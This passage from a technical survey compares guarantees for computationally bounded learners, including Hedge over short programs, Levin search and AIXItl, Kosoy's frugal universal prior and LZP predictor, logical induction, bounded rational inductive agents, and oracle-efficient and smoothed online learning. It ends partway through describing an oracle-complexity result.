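No single learning rate is best for every program length. With the rate for 20-bit programs, the regret bound against a 100-bit program is 2,498 instead of 1,862. The designer can instead run several copies of the learner with different rates and use Hedge to choose among them. Choosing among ten copies adds at most 339 to the regret over 100,000 rounds.

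This learner is closely related to Solomonoff induction, a theoretical ideal for prediction. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains that Solomonoff induction gives simpler hypotheses more weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Hedge also updates by Bayes' rule if the loss is logarithmic and η is 1, because step 4 then multiplies each program's weight by the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Solomonoff induction includes all programs and sets no time limit, so no computer can carry it out. A computer can run this learner, at least in principle, because it limits the programs' length and running time.

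### Covering every polynomial time limit

A learner that must compete with all polynomial-time programs cannot fix a limit on program length or running time in advance, but it can raise both limits as it goes. Suppose it restarts Hedge at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that phase *k* starts at round 2ᵏ and lasts 2ᵏ rounds. In phase *k*, it runs every program of up to *k* bits and gives each one up to *t*ᵏ steps in round *t*.

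A program of *L* bits that needs at most *t*ᵈ steps takes part from phase max(*L*, *d*) on. Adding up the Hedge bounds for all the phases shows that the regret against it is at most

$$2^{\max(L,\,d)} + 2.01\sqrt{T(\log_2 T + 1)}$$

As in Leshem's bound, the first term covers the rounds before the program takes part. It doesn't depend on *T*, so average regret against each polynomial-time program tends to zero.

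In round *t*, the learner runs up to 2*t* programs for about *t*^(log₂ *t*) steps each. The exponent grows with *t*, so the learner's running time eventually exceeds every polynomial. By the simulation argument, no other design could avoid this.

The designer can slow the growth, but then has to wait longer for slow programs. In the schedule above, each program gets 4,096^12 steps in round 4,096, more than 10^43. If the exponent is instead log₂ *k*, rounded down, each program gets about 7 × 10^10 steps in that round. A program that needs *t*⁵ steps then doesn't get enough until round 4.3 billion.

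### Levin search and AIXItl

Leonid Levin used a similar idea in 1973 for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a large number. His universal search runs all programs side by side and gives each *L*-bit program about 2^(−*L*) of the computing time. It stops when a program outputs an answer that passes the check. If an *L*-bit program finds the answer in τ steps, the search takes at most a small multiple of 2ᴸτ steps, plus the time for checking answers.

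Levin search factors numbers as fast as the best factoring program, up to a constant factor, even though nobody knows which program is best. This guarantee resembles asymptotic bounded optimality, which also allows a constant-factor speedup. But if the best factoring program is 1,000 bits long, the constant is about 10^301.

AIXItl applies exhaustive search to agents that act. It is a computable version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI plans its actions with a Solomonoff-style weighting of all computable environments, so no computer can run it. AIXItl considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per round. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of how much reward it will earn. AIXItl keeps a program only if it can find a proof, within a set length, that the program's estimate is never too high. In each round, it follows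 the program with the highest estimate.

AIXItl needs about *t* × 2ˡ steps per round, plus an initial search through all proofs up to the length limit. It can also miss a very good program if the program's estimates have no short proof. Hedge doesn't need proofs, because in a prediction problem each outcome shows how well every program would have done. But when actions change what happens next, the learner sees only the results of its own actions. Jan Poland and Hutter designed a learner with expert weights for this case.

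### Weak and strong feasibility

Kosoy distinguishes two levels of computational feasibility. An algorithm is weakly feasible if its running time is polynomial in the number of hypotheses, or exponential in the length of the correct one. These conditions are nearly equivalent because the number of possible hypotheses doubles with each extra bit. An algorithm is strongly feasible if it runs in polynomial time even for the full hypothesis space.

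Hedge with a fixed polynomial time limit for its programs is weakly feasible. Its computing time is proportional to the number of programs, which grows exponentially with their maximum length. Kosoy also classes Levin search and Solomonoff induction over polynomial-time programs as weakly feasible. The version of Hedge that covers all polynomial time limits needs even more time, because it gives each program a time limit that grows faster than any polynomial.

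In 2018, Kosoy knew of strongly feasible algorithms with proven guarantees only for narrow problems, such as reinforcement learning with a small number of states. She recommended first studying how much data a task needs, then weak feasibility, and finally strong feasibility. One reason to accept weak feasibility for a while is that training large neural networks works well in practice, even though finding a network that exactly fits a set of data is NP-complete in general.

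The learner may be able to avoid running every program if an optimization routine can find the best program for given data, or if the programs have special structure it can exploit. For general polynomial-time programs, standard cryptographic assumptions rule out an efficient method.

### The search for a frugal universal prior

Kosoy's approach to strong feasibility is to replace general programs with a language whose structure makes learning easier. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she calls the goal a "frugal universal prior" and lists four requirements:

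- It gives higher probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions.
- It is rich enough to include sophisticated models of the real world.
- For each hypothesis, an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy efficiently, for example in time polynomial in the lengths of the history and of the hypothesis.
- If there are no irreversible mistakes, an efficient learning algorithm achieves a good regret bound.

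Solomonoff's weighting with a time limit meets the first two requirements but not the others. Kosoy suggests that a time limit may work badly because it is unrelated to how programs are built from parts. Listing every state of the world doesn't work either, because general planning methods need more computation as the number of states grows, and a world of 20 objects with 10 possible states each has 10^20 states.

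One of Kosoy's candidate languages builds models of the world with only two operations. One combines parts that don't affect each other, and the other combines fast and slow processes. Algorithms can find the best policy for such a model in time polynomial in the length of its description. Kosoy listed regret bounds for learning these models as future work. She also thought it plausible that deep learning algorithms such as transformers already learn with something like a frugal universal prior. In a later comment on the agenda, she wrote that the problem was "still very much open".

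Hirahara and Nanashima prove that, under a strong assumption, an algorithm can predict, in time polynomial in *t*, sequences from any unknown randomized program that runs for *t* steps. The assumption is that there is an efficient way to compute, in typical cases, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string within a time limit. Such a method would break modern cryptography, so this approach is unlikely to be practical.

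Kosoy's own work since 2023 has focused on compositional learning theory, which studies how a learner can exploit the way patterns combine. In an undated funding proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy hopes that this will exponentially reduce the data and computing time needed. The first efficient algorithms appeared in March 2026 in Kosoy's *Stringological sequence prediction I*, which uses ideas from data compression to predict repetitive sequences.

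Her main algorithm, LZP, splits a sequence into pieces as the compression method LZ77 does. Each piece is either a new symbol or the longest string that has already appeared earlier. To predict the next symbol, LZP finds every earlier place where the current piece occurs, and each place votes for the symbol that came next there. If the winning symbol is wrong, at least half of the places drop out. In a sequence of *n* symbols, LZP therefore makes at most log₂ *n* mistakes within a piece, plus one on its first symbol. If the sequence has *m* pieces, the total is at most

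$$m(1 + \log_2 n)$$

The Fibonacci word, for example, is built from the strings 0 and 01. Each new string is the previous one followed by the one before it: 010, 01001, 01001010 and so on. The first million symbols of the Fibonacci word split into only 29 pieces, so LZP makes at most about 607 mistakes on them.

LZP counts the votes by searching a compressed version of the history, in time polynomial in the compressed size. Kosoy contrasts this with a predictor that lists every sufficiently simple continuation of the history and takes a vote among them. That predictor makes few mistakes for many measures of simplicity, but it may have to list exponentially many sequences, much like Hedge with its list of programs. For one kind of simplicity, LZP reaches the strong level and still has a good mistake bound.

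Kosoy's *Stringological sequence prediction II* (July 2026) covers a wider range of patterns. It measures a sequence's complexity by the number of equations needed to specify it. An equation can set a single symbol or make two evenly spaced selections of symbols equal, for example every third symbol from one position and every fifth from another. For a sequence of complexity *m*, a polynomial-time algorithm makes at most a constant times *m* log *n* mistakes, but Kosoy found no useful limit on its memory.

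A narrower measure of complexity gives a faster algorithm. In *Stringological sequence prediction III*, Kosoy (2026) considers sequences that a program can build in layers by interleaving shorter ones, like a perfect shuffle of two halves of a deck of cards. For a fixed set of allowed interleavings, the algorithm's number of mistakes and memory use are both nearly proportional to the sequence's complexity. On highly structured sequences, its total running time is nearly proportional to the sequence's length. Kosoy leaves open whether an algorithm could be this efficient for the wider range of patterns.

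These bounds are strong when a simple rule describes the sequence exactly, but weaker than Hedge's when the best rule makes errors. Suppose a 20-bit program predicts bits correctly 90% of the time, with its errors occurring at random. Over 100,000 rounds, it makes about 10,000 mistakes, and Hedge makes at most 853 more. For LZP, the random errors break the sequence into many short pieces, and in the long run its bound rises to about 47% of the rounds, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

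## Other tests of whether efficient competitors can do better

Regret compares totals, so every competitor needs a score in every round. Hedge, for instance, needs the loss each program would have had. Some problems don't provide these scores. A mathematical conjecture may stay open for decades, and the reward for an option may depend on a prediction of what the learner will choose. Logical induction, bounded rational inductive agents and optimal polynomial-time estimators also measure a learner against efficient competitors, but they define success differently.

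### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. Standard probability theory doesn't help, because it gives every theorem probability 1, however hard the proof is.

"Logical Induction" treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 0.3 means anyone may buy or sell a share for 30 cents. Each day, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements.

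A trader is a program that places buy and sell orders every day. It is efficient if it computes its orders for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares in every plausible world, because the truth is not yet known. A plausible world labels each statement true or false, consistently with the theorems proved so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits them.

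Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem prover reaches the statement on day 10, the trader's net worth never falls below −$4.50. From then on, each share is certain to be worth a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever and exploits the market. If the axioms can neither prove nor refute a statement, a trader that buys a share in it every day does not exploit the market, because its losses grow without limit in some plausible worlds.

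Traders can still profit from statements that are never proved or disproved. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone, and shares in φ and ψ cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost 5 dollars. Once the theorem prover has proved "φ or ψ", the shares are together worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world. As *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains, a market that paid out only on proofs would predict which statements are provable. Valuing shares across plausible worlds lets even an unprovable statement have a positive probability.

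Garrabrant and colleagues give an intuitive argument for the criterion and repeat it in a shorter version of their paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). If an efficient method finds a pattern in mathematics and the prices don't reflect it, a trader can use the method to make money. A logical inductor must therefore learn the pattern. For example, if no efficient method predicts distant decimal digits of π, the inductor learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that the *n*th digit is a 7. If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, the inductor learns to give them high probabilities, often long before the theorem prover reaches them.

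### Constructing a logical inductor

The construction combines all efficient traders into one and sets prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing. On day *n*, it does the following:

1. It takes the first *n* traders from a list of all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list.
2. For each trader *k* and each whole number *b*, it makes a copy of the trader that scales down its orders so that it can never lose more than *b* dollars in any plausible world.
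3. It multiplies the copy's orders by 2^(−*k*−*b*) and adds up the orders of all the copies.
4. It searches for prices at which the combined orders gain at most 2^(−*n*) dollars in any world.

Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, provided that each trader's orders change continuously with the prices. Without continuity, a trader could exploit a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. It would profit at every price by buying below 50 cents and selling at 50 cents or above. A trader whose orders change continuously has to reduce its purchases to zero before it starts to sell, so there is a price at which it does not trade.

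The combined trader gains less than one dollar in total, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1. After scaling, the other copies can lose at most 2 dollars between them. So the copy of trader *k* with budget *b* never gains more than 3 × 2^(*k*+*b*) dollars. This limit does not grow with the number of days, but it is about 3.2 billion dollars for trader 20 with a budget of 10 dollars.

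Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time, since it depends on the order in which the construction lists the traders and searches through the prices. The running time must exceed every polynomial, by a version of the simulation argument. If an efficient program could compute the prices, a trader could work out the price of the self-referential statement in advance and place a fixed order on the winning side. Limiting the traders to, say, quadratic time would allow a faster logical inductor, but it would learn fewer patterns.

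There is also no general way to know how long learning takes. No computable function gives, for every theorem and every ε, a day after which the theorem's price stays above 1 − ε. Such a function would let a program decide whether any given statement is a theorem, which is impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) applies the idea to agents that can read each other's programs. Some of these agents cooperate only if they find a proof, within a set budget, that the opponent will cooperate. A logical inductor could give such an agent a probability that the opponent will cooperate while it searches for a proof.

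### Bounded rational inductive agents

Oesterheld and colleagues report that logical induction fails as a decision method when used in a natural way, which is to choose the option with the highest expected reward according to the prices. As Garrabrant pointed out in 2017, it fails because it relies on claims about what would have happened under a different choice. If the agent never takes an option, nobody learns what reward it would have given, so a trader can't profit by correcting a price that is too low. The agent may therefore avoid a good option forever.

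The criterion of Oesterheld and colleagues instead requires the agent to try things out. In round *t*, let α*ₜ* be the agent's estimate of its reward, *r*ₜ the reward it receives, and *h*ₜ the reward that a hypothesis (one of the agent's competitors) promises for the option it recommends. All three lie between 0 and 1. The agent rejects the hypothesis in every round in which *h*ₜ is greater than α*ₜ*. It tests the hypothesis by following the recommendation. If *M* is the set of test rounds, the hypothesis's record after *T* rounds is

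$$\ell_T = \sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} (r_t - h_t)$$

A bounded rational inductive agent meets two conditions. Its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, the hypothesis's record must fall towards minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

Suppose the agent chooses in every round between a safe option with a reward of 0.6 and a gamble with a reward of 1 or 0, depending on a distant binary digit of π. If the agent can't predict these digits, the gamble's average reward is 0.5.

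| Hypothesis recommends | Promise | Average change in its record per test | Consequence for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safe option | 0.6 | 0 | It must estimate at least 0.6 in all but finitely many rounds |
| The gamble | 0.9 | −0.4 | It may reject the hypothesis but must keep testing it |
| The gamble | 0.4 | +0.1 | It must estimate at least 0.4 in all but finitely many rounds |

The agent has to estimate at least 0.6 because the record of the first hypothesis never falls. It also has to earn that much on average, or its estimates would be too high. It can still do so while testing the second hypothesis forever, if the tests become rare. If it estimates 0.6 and tests only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, 10,000 rounds contain 100 tests. These reduce its total reward by about 10, or 0.001 per round, and bring the second hypothesis's record to about −40.

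Oesterheld and colleagues construct such agents with an auction. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that overpromises loses wealth. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which lets it bid again after failures. One suitable allowance for hypothesis *i* in round *t* is 1/(*ti*²), starting after round *i*.

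The agent's total overestimation is at most the total allowance, which is less than 24 over a million rounds. But hypotheses far down the list need a very long time to accumulate enough allowance to win. Against a rival that always bids 0.5, the fifth hypothesis needs about 1.5 million rounds, and the tenth needs more than 10^22.

The auction also needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. As explained earlier, no agent can meet the criterion within the time limit of its own hypotheses.

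### Problems in which low regret is impossible

Because the criterion uses only rewards that the agent received, it also applies to problems in which a deterministic agent cannot have low regret. In one such problem, option A always gives a reward of 1/2. Option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A, and 0 if it chooses B. If the agent chooses A, it receives 1/2 but would apparently have received 1 from B, and if it chooses B, it receives 0 but would have received 1/2 from A. Its regret is 1/2 per round either way.

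A bounded rational inductive agent learns to choose A. One hypothesis recommends A with a promised reward of 1/2, and A always yields at least that much, so the agent must eventually estimate and earn at least 1/2. By the same reasoning, if an efficient program can identify an option and a reward that the option guarantees, the agent earns at least that reward on average in the long run.

Low regret becomes possible again if the agent can randomize in ways its environment cannot predict. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can almost always do this in practice, but they object to a theory of rationality that depends on it. They conjecture that logical inductors with randomized or pseudorandom choices could be used to build bounded rational inductive agents.

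The criterion is less informative about games between two such agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets a higher reward by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Learners that minimize regret end up defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two bounded rational inductive agents can instead come arbitrarily close to permanent cooperation. In their construction, each player defects whenever the other tests a hypothesis that recommends defection. Suppose mutual defection gives each player a reward of 0.3, and a hypothesis predicts a reward of 1 for defecting. Each test then lowers that hypothesis's record by 0.7.

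This is less of an advantage over regret than it appears, because the theorem applies to every outcome in which each player earns more than it could guarantee with a fixed action. Two agents can also meet the criterion by settling on an outcome much worse for both than cooperation.

### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

Kosoy's estimators answer separate questions instead of making a series of decisions. Questions *x* of size *n* come from a probability distribution *D*ₙ, and *f*(*x*) is the correct answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. A polynomial-time estimator *P* is optimal if, for every polynomial-time rival *Q*,

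$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_n}\left[(P(x)-f(x))^2\right] \le \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_n}\left[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\right] + \varepsilon(n)$$

for some small error term ε, which may depend on *Q*. In the strictest version, ε is negligible: for every *d*, it is smaller than 1/*n*^*d* once *n* is large enough.

An optimal estimator can be very simple if the questions are hard. Cryptographers generally assume that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and that such a function can hide one bit of its input so well that no efficient program can guess the bit from the output noticeably better than chance. An estimator that always answers 1/2 is then optimal for questions about this bit. Its average squared error is 1/4, even if a program with unlimited time could recover the bit exactly.

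Kosoy shows that optimal estimates behave much like probabilities. If an estimator answered 0.7 to a large group of questions and the correct answer was yes for only half of them, a rival could answer 0.5 to that group and reduce the average squared error on it by 0.04. An optimal estimator must therefore be well calibrated, except on groups of questions too rare to matter. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem also give nearly the same answers on average.

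The existence results are weaker than this definition suggests. As described earlier, an estimator exists for every problem if it can use advice, and without advice if an efficient sampler can generate questions with estimates of their answers. Neither result gives a negligible error. Both give the estimator a time budget *k* in addition to the question, and the error term only has to satisfy

$$\sum_{k=2}^{\infty} \frac{\varepsilon(n,k)}{k \log k} \le M \log\log p(n)$$

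for some constant *M* and polynomial *p*. The weights 1/(*k* log *k*) give about the same total weight to budgets from 4 to 16, from 16 to 256 and from 256 to 65,536. Kosoy chose them because a rival may use polynomially more time than the estimator, for example *k*² steps instead of *k*. On this scale, the estimator catches up one squaring later, and the delay adds only a limited amount to the sum.

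The condition allows an error of 1, which makes the guarantee empty, for all budgets up to any fixed polynomial in *n*, and even up to *n*^(log *n*). The average error over all budgets up to 2ⁿ, with the same weights, is at most about a constant times (log log *n*)/(log *n*). With logarithms to base 2, this ratio is 0.33 for *n* = 1,000 and still 0.22 for *n* = 1,000,000.

With a budget of a million, the estimator that uses a sampler generates 19⁴ = 130,321 questions and runs about a million programs of up to 19 bits on each one, for up to a million steps per run. A machine that performs a trillion steps per second would need about 38 hours. The running time is polynomial in the budget only because the maximum program length grows logarithmically with the budget.

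Some problems have no optimal estimator without advice. Suppose all questions of a given size have the same answer, which is hard to compute. One bit of advice per size is then enough to answer every question. Kosoy proves that an estimator that is optimal among programs without advice remains optimal against programs with a constant amount of advice, so it would have to be almost perfect on this problem. If no efficient program without advice is almost perfect, no such estimator exists.

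### Kosoy's objections to probabilities for logical statements

Kosoy's work on estimators, published a month before *Logical Induction*, contains reasons to doubt any theory that assigns probabilities to all statements of formal logic. A calculation of known length can settle a bet on whether 7,614,829 is prime. But a bet that there are no odd perfect numbers (numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors) has no such deadline. A search for one might never end, and a proof settles the bet only for someone who is certain that its axioms are consistent.

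The continuum hypothesis says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers, and the standard axioms can neither prove nor refute it. Kosoy thought it much less clear that a probability for such a statement means anything. Kosoy also thought that earlier theories of logical probability either were much further from realistic algorithms or gave weaker reasons to interpret their numbers as probabilities.

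Logical induction addresses part of this criticism. Its prices are computable, and in the limit they form a consistent probability distribution that includes statements the axioms neither prove nor disprove. Kosoy also grants that logical statements cover far more questions than most of the examples in the theory of estimators. But the construction is far from a realistic algorithm, and a bet on an open conjecture still has no date by which it must be settled. Logical induction also lacks a regret bound for an agent that acts, which is the kind of guarantee sought in Kosoy's alignment agenda.

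### Choosing between the tests

| Test | Feedback | Guarantee over time | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low regret with Hedge | Every competitor's loss in each round | An explicit bound for any number of rounds | Yes, if they don't affect later rounds |
| Logical induction | Theorems, whenever the prover reaches them | Only in the limit, with no computable deadline | None |
| Bounded rational inductive agents | The reward of the chosen option | Only in the limit | Yes, judged by immediate reward |
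| Optimal polynomial-time estimators | Sample questions with estimated answers, or advice | An error bound that depends on question size and computing time | None |

Regret is the best choice when outcomes arrive promptly and the designer needs to know how much the learner can lose in a given number of rounds. Logical induction suits questions that may take an unknown time to settle, especially if their answers constrain one another. It is also stricter in one respect, because a trader with limited losses cannot make unlimited profits against a logical inductor, while a sublinear regret bound can let a competitor's lead grow without limit.

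Optimal estimators apply to questions from a known source for which a program can generate practice examples, such as whether a random large number has a certain property. They don't apply to a single question considered apart from its source, because a competing program could have the answer written into it.

Bounded rational inductive agents are suited to repeated choices in which other agents or the environment may predict what the agent will do. But their criterion counts only the reward in the current round. If a recommendation yields a reward of 0.4 when tested and makes much higher rewards possible later, only the 0.4 is included in its record.

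## Replacing the list of programs with an optimization routine

Hedge needs few rounds, but each round takes a great deal of computing time because Hedge updates the weight of every program on its list. Many optimization methods search a huge set of options without listing them. A navigation program, for example, finds the fastest route across a city without timing every possible route. A learner with a similar routine for policies could find the best policy so far without the list.

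Dudík, Haghtalab and colleagues (2017), in *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design*, define such a routine, an optimization oracle, as follows. The learner gives it a list of outcomes *y*, each with a weight *w*, and a precision ε. If *r*(π, *y*) is the reward that policy π would earn on outcome *y*, the oracle returns a policy π̂ from the class Π with

$$\sum_{(w,y)} w\,r(\hat{\pi}, y) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{(w,y)} w\,r(\pi, y) - \varepsilon$$

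An outcome includes everything the reward depends on, such as an input and its correct label. A learner is oracle-efficient if it runs in polynomial time when each oracle call counts as one step. (This oracle suits prediction, where the data show how every policy would have done. Reinforcement learning needs other kinds.)

If the outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, the learner can follow the oracle's answer in every round. Its regret against *N* policies is then at most a constant times √(*T* log *N*), about the same as Hedge's. On other sequences, following the leader can fail completely, as it does in the earlier example of alternating outcomes.

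### Follow the Perturbed Leader

*Efficient algorithms for online decision problems* (Kalai and Vempala, 2005) uses a similar pattern with two policies, A and B. In round 1, A loses 0 and B loses 1/2. After that, A loses 1 in every even round and B loses 1 in every odd round, so the policy about to lose is always ahead by 1/2.

Adding noise to the totals solves this problem. Follow the Perturbed Leader, which goes back to work by James Hannan in the 1950s, does the following in each round:

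1. It draws a random number for each policy from an exponential distribution with mean *s*.
2. It subtracts that number from the policy's total loss so far.
3. It plays the policy with the lowest result.

With *s* = 10, a lead of 1/2 has little effect, and the probability that the learner picks the policy about to lose is 0.524 instead of 1. More noise makes the learner less predictable but slower to settle on the better policy when one really is better. The table compares the learner's regret over 1,000 rounds in the example above with its regret when A loses 1 in every round and B never loses.

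| Mean noise *s* | Regret when the losses alternate | Regret when B is always better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no noise) | At least 499.5 | At most 1 |
| 1 | 197 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 25 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 3 | 50 |

Kalai and Vempala prove a general bound by imagining that the learner draws the noise only once, as a head start for each policy. This doesn't change the expected loss if the outcomes don't depend on the learner's choices. Whenever the leader stays the same from one round to the next, the learner's loss equals the increase in the leader's total. The learner's total loss *L* can therefore exceed the final leader's by at most 1 for each change of leader.

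Exponential noise makes changes rare. If the current leader loses an amount *c*, it gives up the lead with probability at most *c*/*s*, so the expected number of changes is at most *L*/*s*. The noise can also put the wrong policy in front at the end, which costs at most *s* ln *N* on average. Since *L* is at most *T*,

$$\text{Regret}_T \;\le\; s \ln N + \frac{T}{s}$$

With *s* = √(*T* / ln *N*), the bound is 2√(*T* ln *N*), about 2.8 times the bound for Hedge.

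### Noise for a class too large to list

Drawing a separate random number for each policy would again require listing every policy, but some problems have a structure that avoids this. Suppose a driver crosses a square grid of streets, 20 blocks on each side, from one corner to the opposite one, and learns each day how long every block took. There are about 138 billion shortest routes but only 840 blocks. Kalai and Vempala add noise to each block's total time so far and then run an ordinary shortest-path algorithm, which works because a route's time is the sum of its blocks' times. They also give a lazy version that calls the optimization routine in only about √*T* of the *T* rounds and has the same expected loss, as long as the environment doesn't react to the learner's random choices.

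Dudík and colleagues extend the idea to rewards that are not sums. Their learner adds *K* made-up outcomes with random weights to the real history and gives the combined list to the oracle. A small *K* is enough if any two policies in the class earn different rewards on at least one made-up outcome. If δ is the smallest such difference, regret is at most a constant times *K*√*T*/δ, regardless of the number of policies.

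Parity rules are a simple example. Each rule selects some of 100 input bits and predicts 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1. There are 2^100 rules, but 100 made-up inputs, each with a different bit set to 1 and the rest set to 0, are enough to distinguish them all. A rule predicts 1 on the input whose *j*th bit is 1 exactly when it selects bit *j*. The learner therefore needs 100 random weights instead of 2^100.

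The same method can set minimum prices for bidders in repeated auctions. With 10 bidders and 100 possible prices each, there are 10^20 combinations. Dudík and colleagues write each price in binary and use one noise term per binary digit, 70 in all. They make up bids that have the same effect on revenue as this noise.

The class of all short programs does not meet the condition. For each *n*-bit string *z*, the class contains a program that outputs 1 on input *z* and 0 on every other input. Two such programs differ on only two inputs, so the made-up data would have to include all but one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs.

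### The square-root limit for arbitrary policies

Without some structure of this kind, even an exact oracle removes only part of the computation. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) considers *N* policies with arbitrary losses. In one step, the learner can either look up the loss of any policy on any outcome or call an exact oracle. The paper proves that bringing average regret below 1/2 takes total time at least proportional to √*N*.

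The proof hides good policies so that the oracle never has to reveal them. Suppose nine policies form three groups: 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. Each group has one good policy, chosen at random, say 2, 6 and 7. The outcomes are the numbers of the good policies in increasing order. A policy's loss is 0 if it is good and its number is at least as large as the outcome, and 1 otherwise.

| Round | Outcome | Policies that lose nothing | Oracle's answer after the round |
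|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2, 6, 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 6, 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Policy 7 never loses, but each of the oracle's answers is also correct, because the policy it names ties for the lowest total loss so far. Each answer only repeats the policy number the learner has just seen, and that policy loses in every later round. Made-up queries don't help, because the oracle can always answer with one of the policy numbers in the query. The learner therefore has to find the next good policy by looking up losses. With √*N* groups of √*N* policies, it must examine at least about √*N*/4 policies to have an even chance of finding a good one in time.

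Hazan and Koren also give an algorithm that nearly reaches this limit. It samples about √*N* policies at random, and the best of them is probably better than all but about √*N* of the policies that lead at some point. After that, few new leaders can appear, and the algorithm tracks the recent ones.

For programs of up to 100 bits, √*N* is about 1.6 × 10^15, and a computer running a trillion steps per second would take about 27 minutes to complete that many steps. For programs of up to 1,000 bits, √*N* is more than 10^150. By contrast, when the data are independent, a learner with an oracle needs only about log *N* examples.

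### Inputs that are not too concentrated

Real inputs are seldom independent, but they are also seldom chosen by an adversary with no restrictions, so researchers have studied environments in between. An environment is σ-smooth if, in every round, no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed base distribution. If the base distribution is uniform over a million inputs and σ is 0.01, no input can have a probability above 1 in 10,000. At σ = 1 the inputs are independent, and as σ approaches 0 the restriction disappears. The labels can be arbitrary for any σ.

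Threshold rules show why this helps. Each rule has a cutoff between 0 and 1 and predicts 1 for inputs above it. An adversary can present 1/2, declare the learner's prediction wrong, and then present the midpoint of the interval in which the cutoff must now lie. It can repeat this forever, making the learner wrong every round even though some cutoff fits every label. After 10 rounds, the interval is about 0.001 wide. If the base distribution is uniform and σ is 0.01, the next input has at most a 10% chance of falling in this interval, so the adversary can no longer rely on this strategy.

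Two measures of a class's complexity express the difference:

- The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, since no threshold labels a smaller input 1 and a larger one 0.
- The Littlestone dimension is the largest *d* for which an adversary can choose *d* inputs one at a time, each depending on the earlier labels, so that every possible sequence of labels fits some member of the class. For thresholds it is infinite.

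A finite VC dimension is enough for learning from independent data, but learning from arbitrary inputs requires a finite Littlestone dimension. When the inputs are smooth, a finite VC dimension is enough again. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Han and colleagues, 2022) gives a learner for this case that makes one oracle call per round. The learner draws inputs from the base distribution, labels them at random and adds them to the history. These inputs stand in for future ones, because a sequence of *T* smooth inputs closely resembles a selection from about *T*/σ random ones.

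Making the learner efficient makes its regret depend more strongly on σ. For VC dimension *d*, a learner with unlimited computing time has regret of about √(*dT* ln(1/σ)), while the oracle-efficient learner has regret of about √(*dT*/√σ). The table gives the factor by which each exceeds √(*dT*), omitting constants and other logarithms.

| σ | Unlimited computing time | Oracle-efficient learner |
|---|---|---|
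| 0.01 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| One in a million | 3.7 | 32 |
| One in a trillion | 5.3 | 1,000 |

Part of this gap is unavoidable. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that any algorithm that runs in time well below √(*d*/σ) must have regret that depends on σ in the same way as their own algorithm's. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) studies learners that must choose a member of the class before they see the input. Such a learner needs time of about 1/√σ, even though the number of rounds it needs grows only with log(1/σ). Block and colleagues call this gap exponential and leave open how large it is for learners that may see the input first.

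Both methods require samples from the base distribution, which a designer may not know. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its learner attaches a random Gaussian weight to each past input and makes one oracle call per round. It doesn't need σ or the number of rounds as inputs either. (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed this form of the algorithm and worked on the proof with the researchers.) The learner's regret is about *d*√(*T*/σ), ignoring logarithms. This is within a factor of √*d* of the best possible for an unknown base distribution, so computing limits add very little regret here.

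Smoothness is a poor fit for policies that use the whole history. By round *t*, everything in the history except the newest observation is already fixed. If the past could have been any of 2^(*t*−1) strings, at least one has probability at most 1/2^(*t*−1) under the base distribution, so σ can be at most 1/2^(*t*−1). The results are useful when each round brings a fresh input, such as a new patient or image, and the policies depend only on that input.

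### How many oracle calls a learner needs

For arbitrary inputs and labels, Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026), in *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning*, ask how regret depends on the number of oracle calls. Their learner uses a weaker oracle that only answers whether some policy in the class fits a given set of labels exactly. It runs a version of Hedge on possible labelings of the inputs instead of on policies. In each round, it does the following:

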